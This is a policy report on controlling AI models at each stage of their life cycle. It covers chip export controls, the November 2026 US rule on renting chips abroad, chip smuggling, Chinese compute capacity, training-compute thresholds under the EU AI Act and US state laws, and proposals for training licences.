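# Controlling AI models before and after release: training compute, published weights and inference compute

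## The stages of an AI model's life and who can stop it at each

Governments can try to restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) model at several points in its life. Before the model exists, they can limit who may buy the chips or use the data centres that produce it, or place duties on the company that develops it. Once it exists, they can place restrictions on the websites that distribute it, the companies that run it for customers, and the people who use it. Controlling access to computing power ("compute") before a model exists is called compute governance. The United States already does this, and first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022.

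Nearly all current models are neural networks, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the network enormous amounts of text, compare its predictions with the actual text, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After weeks or months, the developer has a file of weights. For practical purposes that file is the model, since anyone who has it and enough hardware can run it. Running the finished model is called inference. A language model generates text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time.

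Training and running a model both consist of large amounts of arithmetic, counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total used to produce a model, and inference compute is what running it uses. A training run uses far more compute than any single answer the model later gives, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute.

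### One model, from chips to users

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because most of its history is public. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released it in July 2024. The best models of 2026 are far more capable, but the stages of a model's life have not changed much.

The model's life began with an order for accelerators, the chips that do AI arithmetic. These were Nvidia H100s. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that ASML has the whole market for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging (joining processor to memory), and one designer sells about 86% of AI accelerators. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers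 five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Fewer than twenty plants make AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

A cluster is thousands of these chips wired together to work as one machine. Meta owns its clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those suppliers can switch off the chips OpenAI uses, but no supplier can do that to Meta because it trains on its own chips. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

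Meta was also in charge of the next stage, the training run. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would have needed about 1,200 years. Few organisations can work on that scale, though the number is growing. Epoch's list, which stops around mid-2025, has 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, all from twelve developers, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. These are estimates, some of them loose. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers the figure from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. The first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Epoch has projected that around thirty models will have passed that level by the start of 2027.

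Meta next fine-tuned the model, training it further to make it useful as an assistant, and tested it. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the main training run. At this stage the developer holds the only copies, and outside testers see only what the developer shows them, unless a law requires it to show more. Some tests, such as those that study what goes on inside the network, require the weights themselves, so the access outsiders get limits what they can investigate.

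Meta also decided how to release Llama, and it published the weights, making Llama an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. They were available from Meta's own site, Hugging Face, the data-science site Kaggle and various partners. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Users reach them over the internet through a chat page or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can identify the users of an API, limit how much they use it and block them at any time. The provider can do none of this to somebody who runs a downloaded copy at home.

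Hugging Face is by far the best-known repository, a site from which people download model weights. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. By August 2026 it had 2.96 million public models, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026).

Most people who use Llama never download it. Cloud hosts, companies that rent out computing power or run models for customers, offer it by the token; in early 2025 a typical price was $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output. Other companies, the deployers, build the model into a product or use it in their own work, often after fine-tuning it again. Users come last. Many people who choose open-weight models therefore depend on a host. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter,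 a service that passes requests on to many different models. One platform's traffic is a small sample of the world's use, but it shows people renting access to models they could in principle run themselves. A host can refuse a customer but can't stop them from finding another host or buying the machines.

### Release and access come in degrees

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range of release options. A developer can give access first to a few chosen researchers, then to paying customers, and publish the weights only on a date set in advance, so that it can learn how people misuse the model while it can still withdraw it. It can offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights. It can also require people to register before they download, shut out some countries, or license the weights for research only. Alibaba released the smaller models in its Qwen2 family under permissive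 licences and the larger ones under tighter licences. Blocking an API account works immediately, whereas a licence binds only people who obey it or who can be found and sued.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which determines whether a component of an AI system is available, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. Access depends on resourcing (the hardware and money to run the model), technical usability (the skill needed to use the model and the tools that reduce that need) and utility (whether the model does what the person needs, for example in a language they speak).

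Llama's weights are free to download, but running the model can require expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that a user running it on their own premises in early 2025 needed at least eight H100s, which cost about $200,000 without the servers to put them in, and twelve to use it at full precision with the longest inputs it accepts. By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs to copy some of its ability) ran on a personal computer. Setting up a large model also takes real expertise, but free software and ready-made chat interfaces make it much easier for everyone, including criminals.

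Who owns the hardware matters as much as how much of it there is. With local hosting, the user owns the machines, so no outside company can observe the model's use. Self-hosting can also mean renting machines from a cloud provider, which knows at least that someone is renting them. In managed hosting, another organisation runs the model and handles every request. The same weights can be used in all these ways at once.

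The framework lists obstacles but does not measure how many people each one stops. Needing $200,000 of chips would exclude most individuals but hardly hinder a mid-sized company, let alone a government.

### What makes a stage a chokepoint

Akimitsu traces the concept of a chokepoint in economic policy to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with authority over a network's central nodes can deny its adversaries access and gather information from whatever flows through. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, applies it to chip fabrication, hardware distribution and user access alike, although fewer than twenty plants make the chips and perhaps a billion people use the models. Three questions help to determine whether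 a regulator has a real chokepoint.

An activity is easier to stop when it must pass through only a few companies, so the cloud industry can be a chokepoint for training a model but a weak one for running a single copy of a finished model. Akimitsu reports that three companies take 63% of cloud infrastructure revenue, and a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips in one cluster may have nowhere to go if the largest clouds turn it away. But SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking of companies that rent out AI chips, tracked 209 providers. Somebody who wants eight chips to run one copy of Llama can try the other two hundred.

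Anyone who holds a chip can refuse to run a model, by disconnecting the chip if necessary, and cloud providers already routinely suspend accounts. Refusing a particular model is harder, because the provider has to know what its customer is running. Sastry and colleagues note that data-centre owners would have to monitor their machines and distinguish AI from other work, with some loss of privacy. The power to withhold matters more here than the power to raise prices. The metal gallium makes up a trivial share of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise would hardly matter to chip makers. An embargo would matter much more, and China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, banned exports of it to the United States in 2024.

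A refusal can be evaded or come too late. A customer turned away in one country can rent compute in another, and a cloud provider has no control over hardware on the user's own premises, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Refusing a new order of chips does not affect chips already sold, and deleting a model from a repository does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

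The table below applies the numbers to each stage. They are rough, and they mix dates between 2025 and 2026.

| Stage | Actor in charge | Rough number of actors | Can anyone undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers, chip plants, toolmakers | 5 main designers, fewer than 20 plants, 1 maker of EUV machines | Hardly. A seller can refuse new orders but seldom gets delivered chips back |
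| Clusters | Data-centre owners | 5 companies hold 71% of AI compute | Yes. An owner can cut off a tenant in the middle of a run |
| Developer | The company that trains the model | 12 with a model at 10²⁵ FLOP or more by mid-2025 | Yes, until a copy leaves the company |
| Decision to publish | The same company | 1 for each model | No, once others have downloaded the weights |
| Repository | Hugging Face and smaller sites | 1 very large site, several others | Only for future downloads |
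| Cloud host | Companies that rent out chips or run models | 209 that rent out AI chips; the top 3 have 63% of the wider cloud market | Yes, for the host's own customers |
| Deployer | Businesses that build on the model | Many thousands, with no common register | Yes, for the deployer's own product |
| User | Individuals and organisations | Around a billion people | A host can close an account, but the user keeps what the model has already produced |

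Far more parties are involved at the later stages. This is one reason so many proposals start with chips, which are physical, countable and made by a few firms. Opinions divide over cloud hosts, which come in the middle. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for a know-your-customer rule, which would require compute providers to identify their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The survey also cites the objection that capable open-weight models make such rules partly obsolete, because their use does not have to pass through a small number of clouds.

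Judged by the three questions, control is strongest at the decision to publish. A single company makes that decision, it is free to refuse, and nobody can get round the refusal without stealing the weights. But the company can refuse only until it publishes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the options between open and closed release, notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it. The remaining questions are why publishing the weights removes so much of the leverage at the other stages, and whether the need for hardware to run them restores any of it.

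## Controls on chips and large computing clusters

To act before a developer has a model to publish, a government must target what the developer needs to build one: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to control because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep other people from using it) and quantifiable, and has a very concentrated supply chain. They rate the other inputs and the finished model lower on almost all of these properties.

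| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The "medium" rating for the excludability of trained models combines hosted models, which belong near the top of the scale, with published models, which belong at the bottom.

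The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. They can cover several football fields and need more than 100 megawatts of power, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) showed that outsiders can estimate a data centre's power capacity from satellite photographs. They bought photographs of a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. From the size and number of the cooling units, they calculated that four buildings could shed enough heat for the computers inside to use 286 megawatts. Moving fans and a plume of water vapour were signs that buildings were in operation.

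Estimating the number of chips from the power took more guesswork. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales which chips filled the racks, and put the working total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Such pictures don't show which model the chips are training, and a determined owner could build underground.

Access to a chip can be restricted because the chip can do only so much work. While one customer is using it, another cannot, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

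Officials can also count chips and rate their speed, but nobody has a good way to measure a country's talent. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI data-centre chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule about them therefore affects very little other computing.

### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, the best-known example of a physical input that governments control. Enrichment plants turn refined uranium ore into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Similarly, data centres use chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. In this comparison, a data centre is like an enrichment plant and a chip is like one of its centrifuges.

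Nuclear controls are an encouraging precedent for controlling AI chips because they have mostly worked. National and international inspectors track nuclear material from the mine to its disposal, and in nearly eighty years nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism. A register of AI chips could use the same serial numbers, inspections and satellite monitoring. Chips are even easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (the main group of nuclear exporters) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

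Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it and inspectors can check its emissions against the material a country has declared. Chips cannot be tracked this way because they emit no radiation. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability also falls every year, whereas the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes little over decades.

The most serious difference, which Sastry and colleagues concede, is that nuclear history has no parallel to the release of a model's weights. A bomb's design has seldom been enough in practice, because whoever obtains it still has to find enriched uranium, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training altogether and copy the weights for free. Uranium accounting is therefore a reasonable guide to controlling the production of new models, but it offers very little help with controlling a model once a copy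 is outside its developer's control.

### Regulating development or deployment

Regulators in most industries concentrate on the finished product and how people use it. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI too, but argue that such rules can't deal with the most severe risks by themselves. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so a regulator has no reliable way to find every copy after somebody shares or steals the weights. Those most likely to cause harm, such as criminals and hostile states, are also the hardest to monitor and the least worried about legal penalties.

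They add that the damage may not depend on the size of the deployment. A regulator that watched only the biggest uses and those in sensitive places such as power grids would miss a user who designs a pathogen with one small copy of a model and passes the design on. It would also miss a developer's use of its own model inside the company before release. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for acting earlier, since it regulates the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

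The case for acting early is strongest for models whose weights are published or leaked, because the provider of a hosted model can still block its users. Regulators could act early without controlling chips, by placing duties on developers or on the decision to publish. Compute matters here chiefly because it is the input regulators can most easily track, which makes it the best way to find out who is building a large model.

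Training compute is a poor guide to whether a small model is dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A specialised biological model with dangerous uses could be trained on a cluster too small for any chip regulator to notice.

### How an export control reaches a data centre

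Under an export control, a seller needs a government licence to send certain goods abroad. A seller of AI chips first classifies the chip using its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest US category starts at a TPP of 4,800.

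American law applies to the H100 even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Chip plants must also presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the rules accept a reason to think otherwise, such as the designer being approved. Without that presumption, a Chinese designer could order restricted chips through a front company.

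Next the seller checks where the chips are going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The seller needs a licence if either location is in Macau or a country in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

Officials decide licence applications under a separate review policy, which they can loosen without changing the list of controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the licensing system, did this in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The revision capped the volume for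 China at half of US volume and required checks on the buyers' own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. According to Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026), Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist.

The controls still apply after delivery, so a buyer who ships the chips to another country or hands them to another company may need a new licence. But the seller may never hear about the transfer.

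Smugglers evade export controls on AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had illegally exported or tried to export. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods. If most of the smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, 140,000 of them would have more computing capacity than is operating at Huawei's Horinger campus.

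A much larger case may be emerging in Singapore, where US officials suspect the company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published by the technology news site The Information, also reported that ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. The suspicion and the sales figure do not establish how many of those chips were supplied in breach of the rules.

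Restricted companies can also get around the controls by buying through affiliates. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, but it soon suspended the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

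### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips could often rent them in another country without breaking US law. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud.

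The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), greatly narrows that exception. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

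"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which is a small cluster for AI training. Running at 30% of peak speed, the rate that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, 760 H100s would need more than five years to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But they could run 95 copies of the finished model, at eight chips a copy. The rule therefore limits how Chinese companies run models abroad as well as how they train them.

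Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips with "knowledge" of the intended use is responsible. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The licence requirement also covers a data centre that received its chips legitimately and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold. In that case, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs the licence. Officials will review applications case by case.

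The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from needing this licence if the bureau receives the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan. The limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to these companies.

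The press release is dated 15 November 2026, the text went on public display the next day, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to the customers in question must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

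The United States cannot easily switch off machines in Malaysia, but it can refuse to let their owner buy more. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but a weak one if the operator already has all the chips it wants. The Commerce Department also says it will consider import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

The design has two notable gaps. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but the same chips can also train language models, so someone has to check how the customer is using them. Second, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A company could try to avoid it by renting 750 H100s at each of many sites that aren't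 linked in this way.

The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. This removes the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of some AI models.

### What the controls have done to Chinese capacity

Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia inside China, but it is far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's roughly 6 million, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. On those figures, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

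Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX and is the largest in the world. Because their chip count is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, which together have about as much compute as 690,000 Nvidia H100s, or three fifths of the compute at Colossus 2.

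China has enough buildings and electricity but is short of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye trace much of the chip shortage to the controls on chipmaking equipment. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC because US restrictions keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Limits on equipment are more durable than limits on finished chips, because an official can reverse a chip licensing policy in a day and smugglers can carry chips across a border, but reproducing a lithography industry takes many years.

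Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, although communication between the more distant ones is slower. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had postponed selling its AI chips abroad. So for now, a country that the United States refuses to supply has little chance of buying from Huawei instead.

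Chinese developers are nevertheless moving to Huawei's chips. Hart describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so this cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about the size of Horinger today. In December 2026 the news site TechNode reported DeepSeek's claim that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Running a model is easier than training one, so this is only partial evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

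Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China would give it more reason to build a supply chain without American parts, which would eventually weaken the controls. The DeepSeek plan fits that prediction. The controls have reduced China's current compute, but they have also given Huawei a captive market.

### Training spread over many sites

Everything so far assumes that training a large model takes a large cluster in one place. In an ordinary cluster, the chips share their corrections to the weights after every training step, which requires extremely fast connections. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, so the links between them can be much slower.

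Large companies already train single models across several of their data centres, as Google did for the largest of its first Gemini models in 2023. Splitting a training run this way makes it harder to detect from the size of any one building, but it does little to get around controls on chip sales, because the company still has to acquire every chip.

Training over the public internet, on machines that belong to many different owners, would be a bigger problem for regulators. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024, using machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on about a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest run of this kind as of March 2026, which trained 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens and used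 about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used some sixteen months earlier, but only an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

If the method worked at a much larger scale, developers could use it to stay under the threshold in the November rule. Fifty separate sites with 750 H100s each would all fall below it. Running at 30% of peak speed and losing nothing to the slow links, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half months. Every public training run over the internet has used less than 1/200 of that compute. It is also unclear whether regulators would count sites that occasionally exchange results as "linked".

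Spreading the work across smaller sites takes at least as many chips as doing it in one place, and usually more. It is a way to get around rules about cluster size and avoid inspectors who look for big buildings, but it is much less useful to developers in countries that cannot get the chips.

### Delay or prevention

China already has enough working chips to train models as large as those that led the field in early 2025, so it is impossible to prevent such models. Again assuming that chips run at 30% of peak speed, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days. At the low end of Cottier and Bye's range, this would take about 108 days. Huawei's chips may do worse in practice, and the campus presumably has other work, but neither would make the job take decades. Colossus 2 could do fourteen times as much computation in the same 48 days.

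The controls mainly affect who can build the largest models at any given time. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative ability. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, so developers with less hardware can eventually reach it. But the compute needed for the best model of the day has kept rising, and the developers with the most chips stay ahead as long as that continues. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may influence "not whether but *when*" certain capabilities become available, and to whom.

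Reports from Chinese developers support the same conclusion. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI*, writes that these developers until recently had three sources of American help: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, the lab behind the Kimi models, expects to keep releasing models if it loses its remote access to Nvidia chips entirely, but expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, and the rule may not cut off its access completely.

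A delay of that length gives governments time to prepare defences, such as fixing software before many more people can use AI to find its flaws. Its value depends on whether governments use that time, and the delay lasts only as long as everyone who already has a comparable model keeps the weights private.

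## Training-compute thresholds and licences for developers

Export controls have little effect on a developer in California or Paris, which can buy as many chips as it can afford. Governments that want to influence such companies have to place duties on them directly. Most laws that do so use a training-compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a developer or model. The European Union (EU) sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California at 10²⁶. Above those levels, a developer may have to notify officials, publish safety documents, test its models or pay for audits, but it does not need permission to train.

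### Estimating the compute of a training run

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

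Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 39 days (3.37 million seconds) at 30% utilisation. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, so the run comes to:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 × (3.37 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the rate in the Commission's examples, the same cluster would reach the threshold in 23 days. The developer can look up its utilisation in its logs, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess it, and could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

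Someone who knows the model's design can use the rule that gave the figure for INTELLECT-1, which needs no information about hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out the corrections. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵. With the same amount of text, a model needs about 111 billion weights to reach the EU's threshold.

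This formula works for models that use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its weights for each token, so only those belong in the calculation. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would give a figure 18 times too high.

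Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute includes fine-tuning and the compute spent on generating private training data, even data that the developer later throws away. It does not include failed experiments or safety tests. Developers are allowed a margin of error of up to 30% in their estimates, but must document their assumptions.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious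 incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't rely on its safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission assesses what the model can do without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

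Developers of smaller models have lighter duties. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Its developer has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not qualify, because it can do only one narrow task.

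These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Andrš (2026) warned in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company keeps in-house.

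The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) noted that the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for these models. Developers rely on a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code helps them demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following formal standards would.

The United States had a federal threshold for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results and other information from developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins, the threshold was 10²³. A separate threshold covered data centres with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on his first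 day in office in January 2025. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP the following month.

States then took over. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 53 as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and give the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

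The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments cut this from $10 million and made the state's summaries of internal-use risk assessments confidential. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $15 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for these companies.

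Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, which readers cannot tell from a public document alone.

### What a licence to train would add

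Under a true developer licence, training above a threshold would be illegal until a regulator had approved it. The developer would apply before the run, stating how much compute it planned to use, how it would protect the weights and when it would stop to test the model. The regulator could refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. Under New York's registration, by contrast, officials learn who the large developers are but gain no power over the next training run.

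Licences were a prominent proposal in 2023. In March that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in September. Biden's order in October required reports instead, and the state laws since then have done the same.

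Other proposals would cap training compute. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that countries ban the development of any system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. No developer could get permission to exceed such a cap, however careful they were.

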